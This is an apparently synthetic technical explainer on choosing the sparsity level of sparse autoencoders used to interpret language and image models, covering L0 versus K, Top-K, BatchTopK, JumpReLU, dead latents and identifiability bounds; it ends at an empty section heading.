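# Choosing how sparse a sparse autoencoder should be: overlap, coverage and disentanglement

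## What a sparse autoencoder does and what its sparsity level means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the long lists of numbers that a larger network computes between its input and output. It approximates each list as a weighted sum of a few parts from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each part stands for something a person can name, such as a country or a cat's eye. They have used SAEs mostly on language models and more recently on image generators. Whoever trains an SAE has to choose its sparsity level, which is the number of parts that may be active at once. This choice affects both what the parts mean and how much of the original list they account for.

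### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In the mathematics below, a list of 768 numbers is a point in 768-dimensional space. Researchers loosely call each entry a neuron.

A network would be much easier to interpret if each neuron responded to only one thing, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons in the models they studied do this, but that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as firing in response to many unrelated features.

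This can happen simply because the architecture fixes the axes of the space while training fixes the directions that carry meaning, and the two need not match (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, in which two features lie along perpendicular directions, one per neuron, and the whole arrangement is then turned by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but no information is lost, and turning the arrangement back separates the features again.

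The more troublesome cause is that the network may represent more features than it has dimensions. This is superposition, and it rests on an assumption about how networks store information, the linear representation hypothesis. According to that hypothesis each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each scaled by its strength:

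x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here w₁ is the direction of feature 1 and f₁ is its strength on this input; f₁ is zero on most inputs. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and so on.

A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with the dimension. A network can therefore store far more than 768 features if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the features whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too.

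How much information superposition loses depends on how often features occur together. Shi and colleagues consider two features, each either on (1) or off (0), stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that only the first feature is on, and a negative h means that only the second is. If both are on, they cancel and h is 0, the same as when both are off. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, reading the features from the positive and negative parts of h explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 89% when p is 0.1 and 99% when p is 0.01. A linear readout explains at most 50%, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore loses little information when features are sparse and the readout is nonlinear, and an SAE relies on both conditions.

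Elhage and colleagues saw small networks learn to use this in training. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The hypothesis also doesn't fit every known feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work that found some concepts laid out in circles, which no single direction can capture.

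"Feature" is hard to define. Below, it means a concept or variable that the studied model represents, whether or not anyone has a name for it. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that humans can understand, but rejected this because a network may well use properties that nobody understands yet.

### The equations

An SAE tries to run the sum above backwards. Given only activations, it has to find a set of directions and, for each activation, the few strengths that rebuild it. It does so in two steps:

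a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset, b_dec, from the activation x. It then computes one weighted sum per dictionary entry, using the weights in the corresponding row of W_enc, adds a second offset, b_enc, and applies the function σ, which sets most of the results to zero. This gives a long list, a, with few nonzero entries. The decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by that entry's direction, a column of W_dec, then sums the results and adds b_dec back to produce the reconstruction, x̂.

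Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small on average over many activations, without specifying which concepts to look for. The only other constraint is a limit on active entries, set either by a penalty in the training loss or by a rule such as Top-K, which keeps the K largest entries and zeroes the rest. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes the Top-K version as selecting K vectors from n and rebuilding the input as their weighted sum.

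Each unit of the SAE, with its encoder row and decoder direction, is a *latent*. The number of latents is the *dictionary width* (the n in that description). Widths vary widely. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents for *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

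Older papers often call latents "features" too. This assumes that each latent matches one feature, which needs checking because a latent may match several or none. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score for a latent is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses what the latent picks out.

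### A dictionary of three latents

Suppose an activation has only three entries, and the features "country", "starts with C" and "North America" lie along the three axes. This example has no superposition, and its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short. The token "Canada" has all three features, and its activation is (4, 3, 1). "France" has only the first, and its activation is (5, 0, 0). Both offsets are zero, and each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction.

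The first dictionary has latents that point along the three axes. For "Canada" the encoder computes 4, 3 and 1. If only one latent may fire, the encoder keeps only the 4, the reconstruction is (4, 0, 0) and the squared error is 3² + 1² = 10. If two may fire, the reconstruction is (4, 3, 0) and the error drops to 1.

Suppose the first latent's direction is instead (0.8, 0.6, 0), which points partly towards "country" and partly towards "starts with C". On "Canada" this latent takes the value 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 and on its own contributes (4, 3, 0). On "France" it takes the value 4 and contributes (3.2, 2.4, 0), so the reconstruction has a large "starts with C" component even though the word starts with F.

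| Dictionary | Latents that may fire | Error on "Canada" | Error on "France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per latent | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| One feature per latent | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First latent blends two features | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The blended direction is an example of *mixing*, where a latent's decoder direction contains components of more than one feature. A dictionary in which each latent corresponds to one feature is *disentangled*. When only one latent can be active, both dictionaries have an average error of 5 if the two tokens are equally common. If tokens like "Canada" are more common, the mixed dictionary has a lower squared error, which suggests why a tight limit can do damage.

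Three easily confused counts differ in this example. *K* is the number of latents that a Top-K rule keeps for each input, fixed in advance. *L0* is the average number of latents that fire per input. With the disentangled dictionary and K = 2, "Canada" uses two latents and "France" only one, because its other latents are zero, so L0 is 1.5. (In real SAEs, K and L0 are nearly equal because, as Gao and colleagues note, the K largest values are almost always positive.) *True L0* is the average number of features present per input, regardless of the SAE. "Canada" has three features and "France" has one, so true L0 is 2.

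In practice, K and L0 differ mainly because many SAEs have no K. *ClasSAE* (2026) compares several designs at a target L0 of about 380. The plain Top-K version has an L0 of exactly 380, a version with a learned threshold for each latent has about 383, and the standard version has 346. For image generators, active latents are counted separately at each position in the image. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid of 64 by 64 positions and 5,120 latents. Ten active latents per position would mean 40,960 activations across one picture, so a small K does not guarantee that only a few different latents appear in it.

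People know the true L0 only when they have built the data themselves. One synthetic model in *Sparse but Wrong* has five features, each present with probability 0.4, which gives a true L0 of 2. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger synthetic model, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so any figure for its true L0 is conjecture.

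### The other meanings of k

The letter k causes confusion in this literature. In an SAE, it is the number of latents that may fire, written as K in this report and often as k in other papers.

Sparsity can also refer to the number of latents available to a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a labelled concept from the latents' values. Karvonen and colleagues allow their probes one, two or five latents and focus on one, since a concept is easiest for a person to use when it sits in a single latent. *ESSI* (2026) reports, for each concept, the smallest number of latents, up to 64, with which a probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe that uses every latent. Limiting the probe doesn't change the SAE, so a probe may read one latent even when 200 fire on every token.

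Finally, k can be the number of latents selected for display in a picture, list or graph. Kong and colleagues use K for the SAE's own setting when they vary the density of a graph of visual concepts. In another experiment, they measure the image regions of the "top-k" latents, with k at 1, 3, 5 and 10. They also write K = 1, 3, 5 and 10 when they count the distinct concepts that appear across 1,000 samples, but there the reader has to infer from context which K they mean. A reader who mistakes a display count for a training setting may conclude that an SAE is far sparser than it is.

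### Few or many

When few latents are active, a person can inspect each one to get an idea of what the SAE has detected in an input, but more of the activation stays unexplained. Allowing more active latents improves the reconstruction, but the latents may start to duplicate one another or blur together. Kong and colleagues show both extremes on a generated picture of a cat. Without a sparsity constraint, the concept graph is too dense to interpret, and with too strong a constraint, it no longer explains how the model produces the cat's face.

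Neither maximum nor minimum sparsity is a sensible target in itself. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as K approaches the dimension of the activation. At the other extreme, an infinitely wide SAE with K = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate latent for every possible activation, but it would be, in their words, "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Even between these extremes, the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction varies a lot. In the *ClasSAE* comparison, a design that sets its own L0 explained 99.1% of the variance at an L0 near 1,184, against 97.0% for Top-K at 380. The design with learned thresholds explained 98.6% at about 383, so most of the improvement over Top-K did not require tripling the number of active latents.

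Researchers disagree about whether choosing L0 is a smooth trade-off or has a correct answer. The usual practice is to train SAEs at several sparsity levels, plot reconstruction against L0 and choose a level to suit the purpose. Gao and colleagues' results are consistent with a trade-off. Raising L0 made explanations based on token patterns worse, but it improved the detection of known concepts until L0 came close to the dimension of the activation. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs across L0 values from 20 to 200, though they regard the reconstruction curve as necessary but not sufficient for judging them. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue instead that an SAE separates the model's features only if its L0 is correct, and that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low.

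The clearest evidence for a correct L0 comes from a small synthetic model with 50 features, where an SAE trained at exactly the true L0 of 11 recovered every feature. *SynthSAEBench*, a larger test by the same two researchers, recommends training SAEs with 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 features, since real SAEs also have fewer latents than their data has features. In this test, no SAE recovered the features cleanly at any of the L0 values tried, which ranged from 15 to 45. Raising L0 made latents miss their features less often but fire wrongly more often, which looks like a trade-off. Most SAE designs did well at an L0 of about 25, below the true value of 34. If real models are like this, even someone who knew a model's true L0 could not simply train an SAE at that value.

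## How the number of active latents is set

Training can set an SAE's L0 directly, by keeping a given number of latents, or indirectly, by penalizing active latents. Every rule starts from each latent's *pre-activation*, z, the encoder's weighted sum plus offset before anything is set to zero. The rules differ in which pre-activations they set to zero and which weights receive gradients as a result.

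### The L1 penalty

Early SAEs for language models used ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Every latent with a positive pre-activation is then active, and nothing in the function itself keeps their number small. Sparsity comes from an extra term in the training loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the latents' values, and the trainer chooses the coefficient λ. An active latent receives a gradient from the reconstruction error and another from the penalty, which pushes its value towards zero. A latent at zero receives neither gradient.

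The penalty removes weak activations but also reduces strong ones, because it grows with how strongly a latent fires. Suppose a latent points exactly along a feature that is present with strength 4. If the latent takes the value a, the loss is (4 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 4 − λ/2. With λ = 1, this value is 3.5, so the reconstruction is too weak even though the direction is right. This is called *shrinkage*. With the same λ, a feature of strength 0.4 would get no activation at all.

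Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained SAEs. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs the values rose on average, as expected if the penalty had held them down. In Top-K SAEs they showed no upward bias. The correction closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two designs, so shrinkage doesn't fully explain why ReLU SAEs reconstruct worse.

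*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off with ReLU. A latent's pre-activation may be slightly positive even when its feature is absent, and ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the latent's bias removes them but also reduces every genuine activation by the same amount.

The L1 penalty can also be lowered without reducing the number of active latents. Halving every latent's value and doubling the length of its decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and L0 unchanged. To prevent this, researchers either fix the length of each decoder direction at 1 or multiply each latent's value by that length inside the penalty.

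### Top-K

*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) dropped the penalty and kept only the k highest activations for each input. Makhzani and Frey tested this by classifying small images, and Gao and colleagues later applied it to language models.

The main training loss is the reconstruction error alone. For each input, its gradient updates the encoder weights and decoder directions of only the K surviving latents. No term pushes these latents' values down, which removes the cause of shrinkage. Gao and colleagues found that, with 32,768 latents, Top-K gave a lower error than ReLU at the same L0. At a fixed L0 of 128, the gap grew with dictionary size.

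At very large K, L0 can fall below K because too few pre-activations are positive. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025, *AdaptiveK*) trained Top-K SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model. L0 matched K at settings from 20 to 320 but often fell short at 640.

### BatchTopK

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to each training batch instead of to each input. For a batch of b inputs, the rule ranks all their activations together and keeps the b × K largest.

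The following made-up batch has three inputs and five latents, with negative pre-activations already set to zero. K is 2, so the batch as a whole may keep six activations.

| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Top-K keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| C | 5.0 | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 4 |

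Top-K must keep two latents for every input, so it keeps an activation of 0.5 on input A that contributes very little and drops the 2.5 on input C. BatchTopK keeps the six largest activations in the table (6.0, 5.0, 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5), which are one from A, two from B and three from C. L0 averages 2 per input with both methods. The gradient again reaches only the latents that are kept.

BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per input, so K need not be a whole number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this to train SAEs at an L0 of 1.8, just below a true L0 of 2.

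The drawback is that whether an activation survives depends on the other inputs in the batch. If an input with more large activations replaced A, latent 4 might no longer fire on C. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a single threshold for all latents after training. They take the smallest surviving activation in each of a number of batches and average these values. The batch above alone would give a threshold of 2.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that, after the switch, an input's active latents no longer depend on the rest of its batch. However, K is then no longer a strict limit even on the average number of active latents, and L0 could drift away from K on text unlike the training data.

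Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 32, it had a lower reconstruction error than Top-K on both models, and replacing the original activations with its reconstructions harmed next-token predictions less. They didn't directly test whether people could interpret the latents, but suggested that they should be about as interpretable as Top-K's because the two methods are similar.

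### JumpReLU

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold θ for each latent during training. A latent keeps its full pre-activation z if z is above θ and becomes zero otherwise. In the example, a shared threshold of 2.5 removes latent 5 from input C. If latent 5 tracked a feature that is always weak, lowering only that latent's threshold to 1.5 would keep it without letting through weak activations of other latents.

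Rajamanoharan and colleagues train these SAEs with the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The penalty is the same whether a latent fires at 3 or at 30, so it doesn't cause shrinkage. But a count is awkward to train on because the ordinary gradient for the threshold is zero. Moving a threshold from 2.50 to 2.51 usually changes nothing for a given input, and when it does, a latent switches off all at once.

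Averaged over many inputs, however, the loss does change smoothly with θ, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its slope:

slope = (average error saved by activations right at the threshold − λ) × (how common such activations are)

λ acts as a penalty for each active latent, in units of squared error. Training raises a latent's threshold if activations near the threshold reduce the squared error by less than λ on average, which makes the latent fire less often, and lowers the threshold if they reduce the error by more than λ.

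The method estimates the slope using only the pre-activations within a narrow window around the threshold. This is a *straight-through estimator*, which substitutes an artificial gradient where the true one is zero. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. The penalty adjusts only the thresholds, so the encoder weights and decoder directions are trained on the reconstruction error alone, as they are with Top-K.

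On Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as Top-K at a given L0, and often slightly better. It also avoids the partial sort that Top-K needs at every step. Human and automated interpretability ratings were about the same for randomly chosen latents from the two designs.

Bussmann and colleagues' comparison with BatchTopK gave less clear results. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK did better on both reconstruction and next-token predictions at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, it always had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at the lowest K, 16.

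### What the trainer controls

| Rule | Latents that stay active | Trainer sets | Resulting L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | All with a positive pre-activation | λ | Known only after training |
| Top-K | The K largest for each input | K | K on every input |
| BatchTopK | The b × K largest in a batch of b | K | K on average in training, roughly K afterwards |
| JumpReLU | All above their own thresholds | λ | Known only after training |

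A sparsity penalty controls L0 only indirectly. To bring JumpReLU SAEs close to L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues used penalty coefficients (λ) of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. Halving L0 took a little more than double the coefficient on the first model and four to five times the coefficient on the second. A value of λ from one model is therefore a poor guide to the L0 it will produce on another, and trainers have to try several values and keep the SAE closest to the target. This also makes comparisons less exact, and Bussmann and colleagues point out that the original JumpReLU tests compared SAEs with noticeably different L0 values for this reason.

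Indirect control may have an advantage, though. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs with a range of coefficients on their synthetic model, which has 50 features and a true L0 of 11. L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of coefficients instead of falling steadily as the coefficient rose. They credit the training recipe, which came from the AI company Anthropic. The original recipe penalizes a plain count of active latents, while Anthropic's sums a function of each latent's value that rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so strong activations all add about the same penalty.

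A plausible explanation for this is that λ sets how much error an activation must remove to be worth keeping. In simple synthetic data, an activation that captures a real feature removes a good deal of error and a superfluous one removes very little, so many values of λ select the same activations. In a real model there may be no such gap between useful and useless activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso obtained JumpReLU SAEs with both low and high L0 on Gemma-2-2b, so a trainer can't rely on λ to bring L0 to a single value there. At high L0, these SAEs did better than BatchTopK at sparse probing.

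### Giving each input its own K

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using exactly K latents for every token is "likely suboptimal" and that constraining the average number would be better. Bussmann and colleagues' results support this view. Their BatchTopK SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The cluster of tokens with the fewest active latents came from the marker at the start of each text, which carries little information. A Top-K SAE would use as many latents on that marker as on a technical term.

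A fixed K also makes a latent's activity depend on how strongly other latents activate. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that a latent can drop out of the active set because others outrank it, even though the evidence for it remains. In the table above, latent 4 fires on input B with a value of 3.0. With the same value on input C, it would still be inactive under Top-K because latents 1 and 3 are stronger. Rephrasing a sentence can have the same effect, and it would then be wrong to conclude from the latent's inactivity that the feature is absent.

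BatchTopK and JumpReLU both let the number of active latents vary between inputs. So does the design in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which treats matches between tokens and latents as a limited supply to be allocated. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) object that the variation in BatchTopK is largely incidental. Several high activations on one input may be redundant or noisy, and a threshold keeps them all. Recent methods are designed to predict how many latents each input needs.

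*AdaptiveK* sets the number of active latents according to how complex a text is. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score passages of 1,024 tokens from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. They then trained a linear probe to predict the score from the model's activation at the last token. On Pythia-70M, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.72. The SAE converts the predicted score into a K between a minimum and a maximum, then applies Top-K as usual. On Pythia-160M, K ranged from 103 for simple texts to 394 for complex ones.

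Yao and colleagues report better reconstruction and interpretability than fixed-sparsity designs across ten language models, with a single training run instead of one for each K. However, the method needs a large set of scored passages (250,000 for Pythia-70M) and a probe trained in advance, and someone still has to choose the minimum and maximum K. Each score also describes a whole passage, whereas L0 counts the latents active on one token, and a difficult passage contains many simple tokens. Even the simplest texts got more latents than a typical fixed setting of 80, so the gains could come from using more latents rather than from how they are allocated. Only a comparison at equal average L0 can show that the allocation helps.

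*SoftSAE* sets K for each input without complexity scores. A small extra network takes the activation and outputs a K between zero and a maximum. Ordinary Top-K would give this network no gradient, because the set of latents it keeps changes in jumps. Stępień and colleagues therefore train with a soft version, which multiplies each latent by a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to the predicted K. A penalty starts to grow as the average K approaches a budget the trainer sets, so the trainer still controls the average and the network only determines how K varies across inputs.

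The soft weights let the SAE evade the limit by storing information in latents with tiny but nonzero weights. Near the end of training, Stępień and colleagues freeze the extra network and switch to ordinary Top-K. The network also adds computation, since its first layer is as large as the SAE's encoder. They claim that *SoftSAE* selects the right number of latents for each concept, but this is hard to check because nobody knows the right number for a real model.

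Other designs loosen K in different ways:

- *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) replaces Top-K with sparsemax, a function that turns scores into weights adding up to 1 and sets the low ones to exactly zero. If one score is far ahead, only that latent survives, and if several are close, they all do.
- *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) keeps Top-K but adds a sparsity constraint on the activations before the selection, in SAEs for vision models. K can then act as a ceiling, with some inputs using fewer latents.
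- Approximate Feature Activation SAEs, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso discuss, add latents until their combined size is close to that of the input. This assumes that features are nearly perpendicular, and in practice it seems to give a much higher L0 than most people consider practical.

### Dead latents

A latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it may stay inactive for the rest of training. Gao and colleagues call a latent *dead* if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. In their experiments, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They also cite an SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

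Dead latents make the dictionary smaller than its nominal width. They don't lower L0 under Top-K, because it still selects K latents from those that aren't dead. In a large dictionary, the average latent rarely fires. With K = 32 and 2 million latents, a configuration that Gao and colleagues tested, it fires about once every 60,000 tokens, and many latents fire far less often.

Gao and colleagues use two remedies. They start each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, so that it responds at first to the same direction it writes. They also add an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which works as follows:

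1. Compute the error that the active latents leave, e = x − x̂.
2. Take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and use their decoder directions to build an estimate of that error, ê.
3. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the training loss, multiplied by a small number, typically 1/32.

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that the error e is held fixed in this step, so the gradient reaches only the dead latents and their decoder directions. The dead latents learn to represent what the other latents fail to reconstruct, until some activate strongly enough to enter the top K. The 512 latents used in this step are separate from K, since they don't contribute to the reconstruction x̂ or count towards L0.

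AuxK adds about 10% to training compute. With both remedies, only 7% of the latents in Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE were dead, though that is still more than a million. BatchTopK uses the same auxiliary loss. The original JumpReLU design had none, but the Anthropic recipe adds a small penalty for each dead latent that grows with the distance between its pre-activation and its threshold. The penalty pushes the latent towards firing without training it to reconstruct any particular error.

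Dead latents complicate comparisons between values of K. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error depends on both K and the number of latents. So if two SAEs have the same nominal width but different shares of dead latents, part of the difference in their reconstruction error comes from how many live latents each has.

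## What theory promises about sparsity and separate features

Low reconstruction error doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's features, because very different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Features are *identifiable* when the data and the constraints on the dictionary allow only one set of them, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering or rescaling the latents.

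Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the role of sparsity with colours. They store three features in two dimensions, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). These directions sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three does not move the point. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) therefore lands on the same point as a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3), and the two cannot be told apart. If at most two features may be present, each point represents only one colour, but salmon and white can no longer be represented because they need all three features.

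In this example the three directions are given. Finding them from data as well requires further assumptions about how features occur together.

### Theorem 4.3: concepts and their parts

Kong and colleagues prove an identifiability result for image generators. They model pictures as a hierarchy in which concrete concepts combine into abstract ones, as wheels, a frame and handlebars in the right arrangement make a bicycle. The arrows in their graph run from part to whole, so a concept's *parents* are its parts and its *children* are the wholes it belongs to. The text prompt is at the abstract end of the hierarchy and the picture is at the concrete end.

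Their Theorem 4.3 places four conditions on the process that generates the pictures:

1. Informativeness: a smooth, reversible function links the concepts at each level, together with independent noise, to the picture. The picture therefore contains full information about the concepts.
2. Smooth density: given the concepts one level up, the probability density of the more concrete concepts has no jumps or spikes.
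3. Sufficient variability: changing a whole changes the probabilities of its parts in enough independent ways. A whole with n parts must have at least n + 1 values with suitably different effects.
4. Sparse connectivity: for every part, some set of wholes has that part in common and no other.

Sparse connectivity separates one concept from another. Suppose "battle" contains a knight and a horse, "throne room" contains a knight, and "farm" contains a horse. Battles and throne rooms share only the knight, and battles and farms share only the horse. Kong and colleagues use the same pair to show how the condition can fail. If "knight" and "horse" always occur together, a model learns them as one concept. Separating them requires data in which one appears without the other, whatever the value of K.

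The theorem applies to a learned model that meets the first two conditions, generates exactly the same distribution of pictures as the true process, and gives no concept more parents than the corresponding true concept has. Each concept in such a model is a reversible function of exactly one true concept.

The proof works from the prompt towards the picture. Each text variable influences a block of concepts, and sufficient variability makes it possible to recover the block as a whole, but not yet the individual concepts in it. Intersecting the blocks isolates single concepts. For example, the horse is the concept that the blocks for battles and farms share. The proof then repeats these steps at the next level, using the recovered concepts in place of the text. The limit on parents keeps each learned block the same size as the true one. Without it, a learned block could contain extra concepts.

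### From edges between concepts to active latents

To apply the theorem, Kong and colleagues train Top-K SAEs at three stages of image generation, usually with K = 10. They then connect latents across the stages using PC, an algorithm that infers causal edges from statistical dependence. They say the Top-K SAEs approximate the theorem's sparsity condition.

However, the theorem limits edges, which describe the whole distribution of pictures, while K limits how many latents are active at one position in one picture. Even with K = 1, a "dog" latent could have edges to hundreds of more concrete latents, one for each kind of fur, as long as no two of them fire at the same position. Conversely, 50 concepts could be active at one position even if each has only two parents.

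A limit on K would imply the theorem's limit on parents only if several things were true:

- All of a concept's parts would have to be active whenever the concept is, in the place where K applies. Then no concept could have more than K parents. But a bicycle's wheels and handlebars are at different positions.
- K would have to be no larger than the true number of parents of any concept. Nobody knows these numbers, and they probably differ between concepts, whereas K is the same for all.
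- The SAEs and the graph would together have to generate the same distribution of pictures as the true process. In fact each SAE only reconstructs activations at its own stage, with some error.
- The latents would need a smooth density. A latent that is exactly zero on most inputs has a spike of probability at zero.

Kong and colleagues partly avoid the problem of positions. Before running PC, they reduce each picture to ones and zeros that record which latents are in its top-K list, so the limit applies to the picture. But a fixed-length list itself creates dependence between latents, because each latent on it leaves one fewer place for the others. Some of this dependence may appear in PC's output as a relation between concepts.

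They acknowledge that nobody can directly check assumptions about an unobserved process, and they rely on their experiments for support. K = 10 gave them more useful graphs than K = 4 or K = 100, and changing single latents produced matching changes in the pictures. These results support using a moderate K with that image generator, but they don't show that the theorem's conditions hold, since an SAE could contain latents that are useful for editing without meeting those conditions. The theorem also doesn't provide a formula for K.

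### The Donoho–Elad bound

Older results from signal processing do limit the number of active entries. They assume a known dictionary and ask whether a different set of entries could produce the same activation. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, are the classical source. A code is guaranteed to be the only one that sparse if it has fewer than

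½(1 + 1/μ)

active entries. Here μ, the *coherence* of the dictionary, is the largest cosine between any two of its directions, ignoring sign.

Suppose two different codes, each with k active entries, give the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero. The direction with the largest weight must be cancelled by the others, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so the sum needs at least 1 + 1/μ directions in total. If 2k is smaller than that, two different codes can't give the same activation.

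For 32,768 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations, the cosines between pairs cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.021. Among 537 million pairs, the largest cosine is about six standard deviations from zero, so μ is about 0.13. The bound is ½(1 + 1/0.13), or roughly 4.3, so the guarantee covers at most 4 active latents. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs at L0 values starting at 20.

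Spreading the directions more evenly helps only a little. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite the Welch–Rankin bound, a lower limit on μ for any dictionary of a given size. Here the limit is 0.020, and a dictionary that reached it would extend the guarantee to 25 active latents. Trained dictionaries can be much worse than random ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that SAEs often contain pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions. One such pair puts μ close to 1, which reduces the guarantee to a single active latent.

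Even when a code is unique, an SAE's encoder may fail to find it. The encoder computes all its weighted sums at once and keeps the large ones, a method called thresholding in signal processing. Schnass (2014), in *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries*, gives the classical condition for thresholding to find the right entries: roughly, the weakest strength divided by the strongest must exceed 2kμ. In the example, this again allows about 4 entries if all strengths are equal, and about 2 if the weakest feature is half as strong as the strongest.

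### Why the bound is pessimistic

The coherence depends only on the most closely aligned pair of directions. Lecture notes from FAU, a German university, give the exact condition for codes with at most k active features to be unique, which is that every set of 2k directions must be linearly independent. Random directions meet this condition as long as 2k is no larger than the number of dimensions. But uniqueness rules out only other codes that match the activation perfectly, and a completely different code may still come very close. SAEs always leave some error, so exact uniqueness is of little practical use here.

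Results that scale as 1/μ² describe typical inputs rather than the worst ones. In the worst case, the interference from k active latents all has the same sign and adds up to about kμ. If the signs are random, much of it cancels and the total grows only as √k × μ, which stays small until k approaches 1/μ².

Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse a readout that works like a ReLU encoder whose weights equal the dictionary directions, for features that are either on or off. If n features in d dimensions switch on independently, the readout identifies exactly the active ones with high probability, provided the number active is at most on the order of d/log n. If it has to work for every possible combination of active features, the limit for random directions is on the order of √(d/log n).

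| Guarantee for 32,768 directions in 2,304 dimensions | Limit on active entries |
|---|---|
| Donoho–Elad, random directions | 4 |
| Donoho–Elad, lowest possible μ | 25 |
| On/off features, every combination, random directions | Order of 15 |
| Random signs, 1/μ² | Order of 60 |
| On/off features that occur independently | Order of 220 |
| Exact uniqueness, random directions, no error allowed | 1,152 |

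The "order of" figures leave out constant factors, so they could be several times too high or too low. An L0 of 100 is well above the range where theory guarantees that an SAE finds the right latents for every input, but theory doesn't rule out that it finds them for most inputs. Whether it does depends largely on features occurring independently, which they don't do in language.

### When the dictionary is unknown

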